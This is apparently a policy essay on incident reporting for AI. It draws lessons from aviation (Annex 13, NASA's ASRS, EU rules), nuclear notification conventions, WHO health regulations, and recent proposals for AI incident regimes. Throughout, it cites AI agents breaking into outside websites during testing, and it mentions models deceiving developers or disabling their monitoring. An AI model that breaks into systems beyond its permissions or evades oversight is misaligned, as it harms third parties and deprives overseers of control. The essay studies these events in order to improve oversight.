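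This makes it impossible to calculate how often agents break out. It also makes comparisons between companies misleading, because a developer that keeps few logs and rarely searches them will find fewer break-ins than OpenAI did and may look safer. A company that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them.

The known cases also come from testing and training, where the developer has good reasons to store everything an agent does. An agent ordering supplies for a hospital could get into another organisation's website the same way as the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. The hospital might have no transcript to search, and the website's owner might see only a visitor it couldn't identify.

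## How aviation reports and shares accidents and near misses

Aviation has separate systems for investigating accidents, learning about mistakes that people would rather hide, and collecting routine reports of problems. The three below are the best-known examples.

| System | Who reports | Who receives the report | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 investigation | The country where the accident happened | The other countries concerned, and usually the UN's aviation agency | No apportioning of blame, and limits on the use of recordings |
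| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anyone, voluntarily | NASA | Removal of names, and a waiver of some penalties |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Aviation staff and organisations, by law | Employers and national authorities, then a shared database | Limits on punishment for honest mistakes |

### Who investigates a crash

The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the main treaty on civil aviation, and its Annex 13 covers accident investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, maintains the annex.

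Suppose an Irish airline's aircraft, registered in Ireland but designed and built in the United States, crashes in Portugal. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), Portugal must notify Ireland and the United States with a minimum of delay, even if some details are missing. It must also notify ICAO if the aircraft is a jet or has a maximum mass above 2,250 kg. OpenAI said the warning about the Medicare portal was late because it needed to validate the facts. An aviation authority could not delay a notification for that reason.

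Portugal then investigates, though it can delegate the work to another country or a regional body. Ireland and the United States each have the right to appoint an accredited representative, who takes part in the investigation with the help of advisers. If the aircraft had come down in the middle of the Atlantic, Ireland would have had to investigate because the aircraft was registered there.

Annex 13 also covers the worst near misses, which it calls serious incidents. These are events with a high probability of an accident, and ICAO notes that the difference from an accident "lies only in the result". The country where one happens must investigate if the aircraft is above 2,250 kg. If that country doesn't know about it, for instance because only the crew noticed, the country of registration or of the airline must send the notification. AI needs a rule like this even more, because the developer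 may be the only one who knows about a break-in abroad.

The deadlines come in stages:

- Within 30 days, the investigating country sends ICAO a preliminary report, which ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* says it may mark as confidential. For accidents that attract heightened public attention, Annex 13 recommends publishing one.
- Before finishing, it sends a draft of the final report to the participating countries. They have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. According to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade association, it should attach any comments it rejects.
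- It publishes the final report within 12 months if possible.
- If it misses that target, it publishes a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

### Prevention, blame and the cockpit recording

Under Annex 13, the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Courts can still decide who is liable, but in separate proceedings. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, since the regulator's rules may have contributed to the accident.

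Investigators can restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical information, air traffic control recordings and their own analysis. A prosecutor who wants a cockpit recording has to persuade an authority designated by the country that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. The authority can decide in favour of disclosure, so a pilot can't be certain that a court will never hear the recording.

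Aviation rules require airliners to carry recorders and limit what others may do with the recordings. Because people may be tempted to record less when the evidence could be used against them, this seems better than relying on them to volunteer it.

### Reports that never appear

ICAO cannot make a country finish an investigation. A country can depart from most of Annex 13 if it tells ICAO, and one that simply misses a deadline faces little more than criticism.

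ICAO acknowledged in March 2026 that some countries had stopped investigations or handed them over entirely to other organisations, so the final report came late or not at all. Seven aviation bodies, including the pilots' federation IFALPA, have complained about the same thing. The law firm DAC Beachcroft argues that failing to publish a report may itself be a safety failure, because manufacturers and airlines can't act on recommendations they haven't seen.

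One example is China Eastern Flight 5735, which crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. According to MiGFlug's *ICAO Rewrites the Crash Investigation Rulebook*, China was still withholding its final report when ICAO announced its changes. The report was about three years late by then, since the 12-month target fell in March 2023. MiGFlug, a commercial blog and a weak source, exaggerates by calling it four years overdue.

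The aircraft was a Boeing, so the United States had the right to take part in the investigation, but not a right to publish. If the investigating country has published nothing, a participating country can ask for its consent to release a statement on safety issues. It may release the statement if it gets no answer within 30 days, but not if the investigating country refuses. If a country doesn't investigate at all, others can ask to take over on similar terms, but they don't automatically get access to the wreckage.

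ICAO's amendment to Annex 13 deals mainly with conflicts of interest, which can arise when an accident may have involved an attack or sabotage. It suggests that countries delegate the investigation in such cases or invite observers, and it clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence. It applies from 23 November 2028. Delegating and inviting observers remain optional, so the countries most likely to suppress a report can decline to do either.

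### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. When it was 44 nautical miles away, a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. During the descent he noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on his chart, but decided it didn't apply to his route. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

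Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that this airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for passing such a warning to other airlines.

This is accurate but leaves out a lot. According to the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US investigator, the crew had used an anonymous reporting programme that their airline had started that January. The airline then contacted the Dulles control tower, run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The airline's representative came away believing that controllers would in future clear flights for this approach about 30 miles out and watch them on radar unless they were too busy. The airline also showed the chart to several of its pilots,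 who all read it correctly. For these reasons, the airline made no recommendation to the FAA and only sent a notice to its crews.

The FAA, which regulates US aviation, had known about the wider confusion for years. The US Air Force questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970 TWA itself warned the FAA that unclear clearances could be disastrous. That December the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misinterpretation, but cancelled it six months later. The NTSB criticised the FAA for not responding to these concerns.

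A national reporting system could have brought the October warning to TWA's pilots, which might well have prevented the crash. About half an hour earlier, a pilot with a similar clearance had asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed safely, so a crew that knew about the ambiguity could have avoided the danger by asking the same question. But better reporting would not have fixed the regulator's response, because the regulator had received the warning and done too little about it.

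### What a pilot sends to NASA

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, but the agency also fines pilots and suspends their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the FAA's admission that this enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System on 15 April 1976.

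Suppose a pilot with clearance to descend to 5,000 feet goes down to 4,000 by mistake, notices and climbs back. The pilot can send NASA an account of what happened, on a form with a strip for the pilot's name and contact details. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes what happens next:

1. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA forwards it with the names still on it, to the FAA and either the Department of Justice or the NTSB.
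2. Otherwise, an analyst reads the report and can contact the pilot if anything is unclear. NASA employs retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots, for this work.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything in the report that could identify the pilot or others involved.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who may be able to fix it, without identifying the pilot.

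The pilot gets two protections. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to take action against the pilot, again except for crimes and accidents. But the FAA might discover the altitude error some other way, for example from radar data, and the second protection is for that case. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

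- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the pilot lacked the necessary qualifications or competence
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it

The returned strip is that proof, so the pilot holds the only document that links the report to a name. The FAA says confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

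Anonymity also prevents NASA from asking the pilot further questions once it has returned the identification strip. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. A report is therefore a lead for someone else to check, unlike the finding of an Annex 13 investigation.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and now generally gets over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 266 from air traffic controllers. It issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports. NASA has specialist staff, so it can read thousands of reports about minor events to find the few that lead to alerts.

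### Compulsory reports in Europe

Since November 2015, EU Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation staff to report listed types of event that could pose a significant safety risk. They usually report to their employer and must do so within 72 hours. The employer has another 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority. If the employer finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority its first analysis within 30 days of the original report and, as a rule, its final results within three months.

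National authorities copy the reports, without personal details, to the European Central Repository, a database that aviation authorities and accident investigators across the EU can search. If an Irish crew descended too early on a confusing approach to a Spanish airport, Spanish officials could find the report and look for similar ones from other airlines. The database isn't open to the public, but an airline or manufacturer can request information for safety purposes.

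Reports from different countries can be searched together only if they describe events in the same terms, so the regulation sets mandatory fields and a common classification compatible with ICAO's. Investigating countries also send ICAO a coded summary of each case, with the aircraft model, the phase of flight and the type of occurrence.

The protection for reporters is broader than the American waiver in one respect, because it also binds employers. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report, and authorities may not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach that they learned about only from a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and criminal law can still apply. People can also voluntarily report events that aren't on the list.

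### Did confidential reporting make flying safer?

The evidence that confidential reporting finds hazards is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced air accidents, although people often credit it with the fall in accidents since the 1970s.

The TWA 514 crash shows the difficulty, because it led to several changes at about the same time. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the agency also changed its rules for pilots and controllers, added altitude alerts to controllers' radar, and ordered airlines to install ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain. Clearer approach charts followed in later years.

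The FAA calls the warning systems the most significant of these changes. It says they and their successors helped reduce the rate of crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million. Airlines had to install the systems by December 1975, four months before NASA's reporting system opened, so reports to NASA's system could not have prompted the requirement. Training, engines and navigation have also improved since then.

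NASA says its reports contributed to the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation and tasks in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and to the early development of collision-avoidance equipment. It concedes that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. NASA is describing its own programme, but a link between a report and a specific rule is better evidence than a falling accident rate.

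The number of reports doesn't show whether flying has become safer either. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in one year and report 5% of them, which gives 50 reports. The next year they make 800 errors and report 10%, which gives 80. Reports have risen by 60% even though errors have fallen by 20%. NASA doesn't know how many errors go unreported, so it can't tell whether a rise like this comes from more errors or more reporting. The penalty waiver skews the figures further, because pilots who may have broken a rule have an extra reason to file a report.

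Accident rates don't have this problem, since investigators learn of nearly every airline accident and airlines know how many flights they operate. The Tribune gives a worldwide rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024. But accidents are now so rare that they make a poor test of any one safety measure. At the 2025 rate, an airline with 200,000 flights a year would expect one accident about every four years. The airline might need decades of data to notice if a new reporting programme halved its accident risk.

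A fairer test would compare airlines that started such programmes at different times, and count a more common event that flight recorders capture automatically, such as unstable approaches. Until someone shows an effect this way, the main argument for confidential reporting is that it reveals hazards nobody would otherwise mention. That is a good enough reason to have it, since it costs little compared with a crash, but it doesn't prove that a similar system would make AI safer.

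### What aviation has that AI lacks

The Annex 13 process can start with a notification because people always notice when an airliner crashes. But a break-in by an AI agent may stay hidden until the developer searches its own logs, as the one at the Medicare portal did.

Airliners also carry standard recorders that investigators know how to read, while each AI company decides what to log and in what format. AI has a potential advantage over aviation, because a developer can store everything an agent read and wrote and then run the same task again, whereas investigators can't repeat a crashed flight with the same crew.

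The American waiver works because a pilot has a licence that the FAA can promise not to suspend. A hospital clerk or software engineer who makes a mistake with an AI agent usually has no licence to protect, and is more likely to fear their employer than a regulator. The European rule suits them better because it restricts what employers can do.

Airlines fly a small number of aircraft types, often for decades, so a finding about one aircraft can protect thousands of others. AI models change much faster. A provider might withdraw a model before a 12-month investigation ended, and its successor might not have the same fault. However, many companies build products on the same few frontier models, so a finding could still apply widely. A provider can also update a model for all its customers much faster than airlines can modify a fleet.

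Finally, countries agreed in advance who would investigate a crash. The rules depend on where the accident happened and where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. They would fit the Medicare break-in fairly well, with Australia as the country of occurrence and the United States as the country of design. They would be harder to apply if a Dublin hospital's agent, running on an American model and rented servers in Finland, damaged a supplier's system in India. The agent has no registration, and each of the four countries could claim an interest or say that another should investigate.

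## How nuclear safety and public health report across borders

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. People abroad learned of the accident two days later, after employees set off radiation monitors at the gates of Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 km away. According to the Swedish geological survey's page *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, people initially thought that Forsmark itself was leaking, and the plant evacuated everyone not needed for safe operation.

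The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how Sweden found the source on 28 April:

- At about 10:00, the institute heard about the alarm. It soon received similar reports from a research centre 200 km down the coast, and Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had also measured higher radiation.
- At 12:15, Sweden's defence research institute heard about the suspected leak and analysed an air filter from Stockholm. The proportions of different radioactive substances on the filter showed that a reactor had had an accident somewhere.
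- By about 13:00, weather data had traced the air back over the western Soviet Union. This ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening.

Sweden could do this in three hours because it already had the equipment for another purpose. The air filters belonged to a network that checked whether countries were obeying bans on nuclear tests. Sweden also had 25 permanent radiation-monitoring stations dating from the weapons tests of around 1960. Some had recorded rising radiation on 27 April, but the institute didn't start collecting their data systematically until the next morning. Similarly, OpenAI's logs contained evidence of the Medicare break-in well before anyone looked at it.

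An earlier warning would have helped even a country that could do nothing about the reactor. Sweden had to decide quickly how much radioactive iodine it would accept on pasture, and then keep dairy cows indoors where the level was higher. With two more days, it could have prepared these measures before the cloud arrived.

### The duty to warn

Countries meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

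In the text reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the duty to notify depends on three conditions:

1. The accident involves a listed facility or activity under the country's jurisdiction, such as a reactor, a fuel plant or the transport of radioactive waste.
2. Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
3. The release has crossed a border, or may do so, and could matter for another country's radiological safety.

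Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a country may have to give notice before any radiation has crossed its border. But the Convention doesn't specify how much radiation would matter, so the country where the accident happened, which has the most to hide, is the first to judge whether it must report. A country also may not have to report a severe accident if the radiation stays within its borders. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania wrecked a reactor core but released little radiation that could have mattered in another country, so the Convention, had it existed then, probably wouldn't have required the United States to tell anyone.

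If the conditions are met, the country must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every country that is or may be physically affected. This first message covers only what happened, when and where. The country must then "promptly" send information that would help others limit the harm, including the known or assumed cause, the type and amount of radioactive material, the weather and its own protective measures. It has to provide only the data it has at the time, but must send updates as the emergency develops.

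The IAEA passes the first message to all the parties, to its own members and to any other country that may be affected. It provides later details on request, and a country can supply them in confidence. Each country must name a contact point that is available at all times. By contrast, OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went to an inbox for tips from the public.

Accidents with nuclear weapons are not on the Convention's list. Under Article 3, countries "may notify" others of accidents outside the list, but they do not have to. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have said they intend to report weapons accidents. The list does include "any nuclear reactor wherever located", so it seems to cover naval reactors.

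The Convention sets no penalty for failing to report. A country can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any country can opt out of both procedures when it joins.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A duty to warn about accidents does not spread the lessons from smaller events that might prevent accidents. The nuclear industry had already failed to share such lessons within a single country.

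In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The valve was supposed to let out steam when the pressure in the cooling system got too high, then close. While it was open, the reactor was losing water, but the water level rose in the tank the operators were watching, so they thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The event had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

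Several people realised how dangerous this could have been. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, wrote that the same event at full power might well have left the core uncovered and damaged the fuel. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at the company asked for clearer instructions to operators. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, warned of the same mistake in January 1978. That April, an engineer at another power company sent his own analysis to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to respond. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants what operators should do.

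On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The water level rose again, and the operators cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. If the operators had left the cooling on, the core would have survived even with the valve open.

Even if a warning had been sent, it might not have reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Analysts without nuclear training screened reports from other plants, and the reports could take months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere. For a report to be useful, someone who receives it has to recognise its importance and change what people do.

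The accident also showed the value of good records. A control room light showed that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close, but not whether the valve had closed. An AI agent's log has the same weakness if it records instructions but not outcomes. The printer that listed alarms fell more than two hours behind and then jammed. Investigators got much of their information from a data recorder that the regulator didn't require. Babcock & Wilcox had installed it temporarily when the plant started up and never removed it.

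### Confidential reports between countries

The main international system for sharing such lessons is the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, or IRS. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency set it up in 1978, and the IAEA opened it to all its members with nuclear power programmes in 1983. In 2022, 37 countries participated, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*. The IAEA runs similar systems for research reactors and fuel facilities.

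The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) describes how the reporting system works. Each country appoints a coordinator, who decides which events would interest other countries. Reporting is voluntary, although a separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, obliges its parties to share important experience through existing channels. If the information is urgent, the coordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month. The main report then describes the event, its causes and consequences, corrective actions and lessons for others. An engineer in Finland, for example, can use search terms to look for earlier faults in the same kind of diesel generator.

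The public cannot read these reports. Users need a password and get access according to their need to know. The Nuclear Energy Agency says the restriction encourages people in the industry to be open about what went wrong. But outsiders can't check whether a country reports its embarrassing events as well as its interesting ones. The agency partly makes up for this by publishing general lessons every few years.

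Countries submitted 246 reports to the IRS in 2015–2017, or about 80 a year. NASA's aviation reporting system receives 80 in about six hours. The two systems have different purposes. NASA collects raw accounts from individuals and looks for patterns, while IRS coordinators select events that somebody has usually already analysed. A system for reporting AI failures modelled on the IRS could run with a small staff, but it might not capture the scattered minor failures that reveal a common fault.

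The annual number of IRS reports fell from 231 in 1985 to 77 in 2018. As with NASA's reports, the decline doesn't show whether safety improved, and the Nuclear Energy Agency warns against using the numbers to judge it. The agency also reports a more serious weakness, that some events reported in 2015–2017 were similar to events from earlier years, which suggests that plants had not always applied the earlier lessons.

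Plant operators also have their own channel. After Chernobyl, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which first met in Moscow in 1989. Its members exchange reports on events and send teams of experienced staff to review one another's plants. The results are confidential, so a plant manager can admit a weakness to people who run similar reactors without disclosing it to a regulator. However, this can leave regulators less informed than the companies they supervise. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that operators typically have several sources of information on events, including ones they run themselves, while regulators have fewer.

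### A number for the public

In 1990 the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) so that people without access to confidential reports, such as journalists, could tell how serious an accident is. Level 0 events have no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Three Mile Island is rated level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated level 7.

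The country where the event happened chooses the level, and its first choice may be wrong. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised the rating to 5 six days later and to 7 a month after the accident began. A scale for AI incidents would have the same problem. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it couldn't have known how many other organisations might be affected, so any rating that day would have been largely a guess. It would have been reasonable to publish a rating marked as provisional, but not to delay warning other countries until there was one.

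### What countries must tell the World Health Organization

Infectious diseases cross borders as radiation does, but a new disease can be much harder to recognise than a damaged reactor. The International Health Regulations bind almost every country, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, administers them. Countries rewrote them in 2005 after the outbreak of SARS, which was not one of the few named diseases that the older rules covered.

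The current rules use both a list and a test. A country must always notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza from a new subtype, or SARS. For other events, officials answer four questions and must notify if the answer to at least two is yes. Suppose Irish doctors find 12 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause, three of whom have died:

| Question | Answer in this case |
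|---|---|
| Is the effect on public health serious? | Yes, three of the 12 patients have died |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes, the patients' tests match no known disease |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Not yet known |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Probably not at this stage |

Ireland would have to notify WHO, even though nobody knew the cause or whether the disease could spread. Under most AI reporting laws, the first question is instead whether a listed harm has already happened.

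Under Article 6, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a country must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment of the information. Countries are supposed to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so WHO should be notified within about three days of such a report reaching the national authorities. Without a limit on assessment, a country could delay notification indefinitely by continuing to assess. An AI reporting deadline that started only after a company had validated the facts would need a similar limit.

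WHO can use reports from sources other than governments, such as news media and doctors, and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country must send at least an initial reply or acknowledgement within 24 hours. If the country refuses WHO's offer to work together, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk justifies it. Countries must also tell WHO about certain risks they detect outside their own territory, for example when a traveller arrives with a dangerous infection.

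### The amendments of 2024

Countries amended the Regulations in June 2024. According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the changes were due to take effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries, and a year later for four that had rejected an earlier set of amendments. The 24-hour limit remains. Each country must now have a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, in addition to the contact point already required.

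The amendments also create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". WHO can declare one when a disease needs rapid international action and is already spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and seriously disrupting society, or is at high risk of doing so.

These amendments apply to a country automatically unless it rejects them in time, whereas a new treaty applies only to countries that ratify it. Governments that want to stay out must therefore act, and most governments did not. The United States and a few others rejected the amendments, mostly on grounds of national sovereignty, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries that considers the rejection misguided. As a result, countries now follow different versions of the same rules.

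### When countries report late or only in part

WHO learned of the first known cluster of COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a public statement by health officials in Wuhan. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January, and they sent details of 44 cases on 3 January. At least one Chinese laboratory had sequenced the virus's genome by about 3 January, but nobody published it until 11 January. Other countries needed the genome to develop their own tests.

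A less prominent case in Tanzania shows the limits of WHO's power more clearly. In September 2019, WHO heard unofficially about a suspected death from Ebola in Dar es Salaam and repeatedly asked for details. Tanzania replied that it had no Ebola cases, but didn't provide the clinical data or agree to have an outside laboratory confirm its tests. WHO then publicly described what it had asked for and not received. No case was ever confirmed, so Tanzania may have been right, but other countries couldn't check.

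The Regulations bound both countries, but WHO could not compel either to provide more. It cannot fine a government or search its laboratories. The 2024 amendments added an advisory committee to help countries carry out the rules, but it cannot punish them. Legal duties probably still help, because they give officials who want to report a reason to do so and make silence harder to defend. Nobody can measure how much they help without knowing how many events countries leave unreported.

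### South Africa and the Omicron variant

A country can have good reason to regret reporting promptly. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa identified a new variant of the COVID-19 virus with an unusual number of mutations. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. By 26 November, Britain had banned flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too.

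South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the travel bans were like punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. There was also a case for the bans, since a warning is of little use if governments aren't allowed to act on it. The governments that imposed them knew little about the variant, and even a few days' delay might have given them time to test and vaccinate more people.

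That argument is less convincing as a reason for the governments' choice of countries. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported the variant, but the United States did not impose similar bans on European countries where it appeared. Travellers from southern Africa faced restrictions largely because scientists there had looked for the variant early and reported what they found.

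Under the Regulations, a country that significantly disrupts international traffic must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask it to reconsider but can't overrule it. Under the fourth question in the notification test, a significant risk of travel bans counts as a reason to notify, but that risk also gives a government worried about tourism a strong reason to keep quiet.

A country that reported an AI failure could face the same treatment. If it disclosed that one of its companies had lost control of a model, other governments might block that company's products, while a country that had hidden a similar failure would keep its customers. Countries could agree in advance to base restrictions on the danger and apply them equally to any system with the same fault. This wouldn't stop every overreaction, but the reporting country could cite the agreement when it objected to one.

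### What an AI system could borrow

The nuclear system separates a fast warning from a slower, confidential explanation. For the Medicare break-in, OpenAI could first have told the Australian government only how its agent got in and what the company didn't yet know. A full report, restricted to people who needed it, could have followed weeks later, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to publish anything about its internal systems.

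Automatic triggers, which Gomez and colleagues recommend for AI, work best for events that people can verify quickly. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, and a company can usually establish whether a copy of its model's weights has left secure storage. Identifying a "loss of control" is more like applying the four-question test, because people have to judge how much control the developer had and whether it could have regained it.

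WHO's right to act on other people's reports may be even more useful. An AI body with that right could have taken Hugging Face's account of the intrusion and asked the governments of countries with major developers to find out whether one of their companies was responsible. The gain would have been small in that case, because OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, but it could have been much larger with a less cooperative developer.

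### What an AI system could not copy

In 1986 Sweden could work out that a nuclear accident had happened in the Soviet Union by analysing an air filter and the wind direction. A country can also sequence a virus from one sick traveller without help from the country where the outbreak began. By contrast, an AI model that deceives its developer or disables its monitoring inside a company's network leaves nothing for another country to measure. Even when an agent attacks an outside system, the victim may notice only what looks like an ordinary intrusion or, like Hugging Face, be unable to tell whose agent it was.

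Governments have less incentive to report an internal AI failure than a radiation release. A government that knows its neighbours will detect the radiation gains little from staying silent and may lose a lot of trust. With an internal AI failure, the company and its government may reasonably expect that nobody else will find out.

The Convention can place the duty to notify on the state because governments license nuclear reactors and know where they are, but a government may have no idea what an AI company is testing. The Convention also tells a country to warn other countries that are "physically affected", which it can identify from a map and a weather forecast. A flaw in a widely used AI model could affect customers in a hundred countries at once, and the provider may be the only one with a list of them.

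An international duty on governments to report AI failures would therefore not be enough. Each country would also need a law requiring companies to report failures to the government and keep the logs behind those reports, because a government can't warn other countries about a failure it doesn't know about.

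## Who receives a report, what protects the reporter, and who investigates

Within one country, an AI incident report can go through six stages. Someone files it, the recipient sorts it, the companies involved preserve evidence, somebody investigates, the company at fault makes corrections, and others learn what went wrong.

Suppose an AI agent that an Irish developer is testing breaks into the website of the Dublin hospital's syringe supplier and copies a price list. Three weeks later, one of the developer's engineers finds the break-in in a log. The supplier has noticed only some odd traffic. Whether anyone outside the developer learns more depends on who would receive a report and what would happen to the company that sent it.

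### What nine other industries do

In their November 2025 study, Wei and Heim reviewed US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments |
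| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the danger has developed | A flaw, exposure to the flaw, a near miss, actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What the recipient does next | Share the information, publish it, audit the company, take regulatory action |

Mandatory reports mostly come from companies, concern severe harm and go to a regulator. Agencies without the power to punish tend to run the systems meant for learning. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to ask for reports that could make it look bad, which is another reason to give some of the work to a different body.

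Companies may not take part even when an independent body receives the reports. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, modelled on the one for pilots, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective.

The best evidence that reporting changes behaviour comes from US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general and offer no immunity in return. Wei and Heim cite a study finding that these laws reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

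AI policymakers can learn only so much from these industries. Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting, so their study can show what established systems have in common but not why others failed. It covers only the United States and doesn't weigh costs against benefits. Wei and Heim also doubt that the pilots' system would suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and make products that can cause harm in almost any industry. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have virtually no unions.

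### Filing and triage

Several people could report the break-in at the syringe supplier, and each would know something different. The engineer has the agent's log, the supplier has its server's log, and a hospital clerk might notice only that the website is down. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a system that would take reports from all of them. The brief, written for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory reports of incidents that the law covers, voluntary reports of those it doesn't, and an easy way for members of the public to file their own.

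Extra reporting channels bring in extra information. In a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7%. But a public hotline for AI might receive few reports. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. Companies that sell AI products would therefore need to pass on serious complaints.

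GovAI's brief of September 2026 covers more of the stages, with seven recommendations for lawmakers:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
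6. Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Alejandro Ortega's *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) describes a narrower scheme. Before deploying a frontier system, the provider would have to make a case that it doesn't endanger national security. After deployment, the provider would have to notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help decide how to change the provider's safety and security procedures. This would give the government a role in correcting the fault, which it lacks under voluntary schemes. But because the duty to report starts at deployment, it would not cover an agent still in testing, such as the one that broke into the syringe supplier's website.

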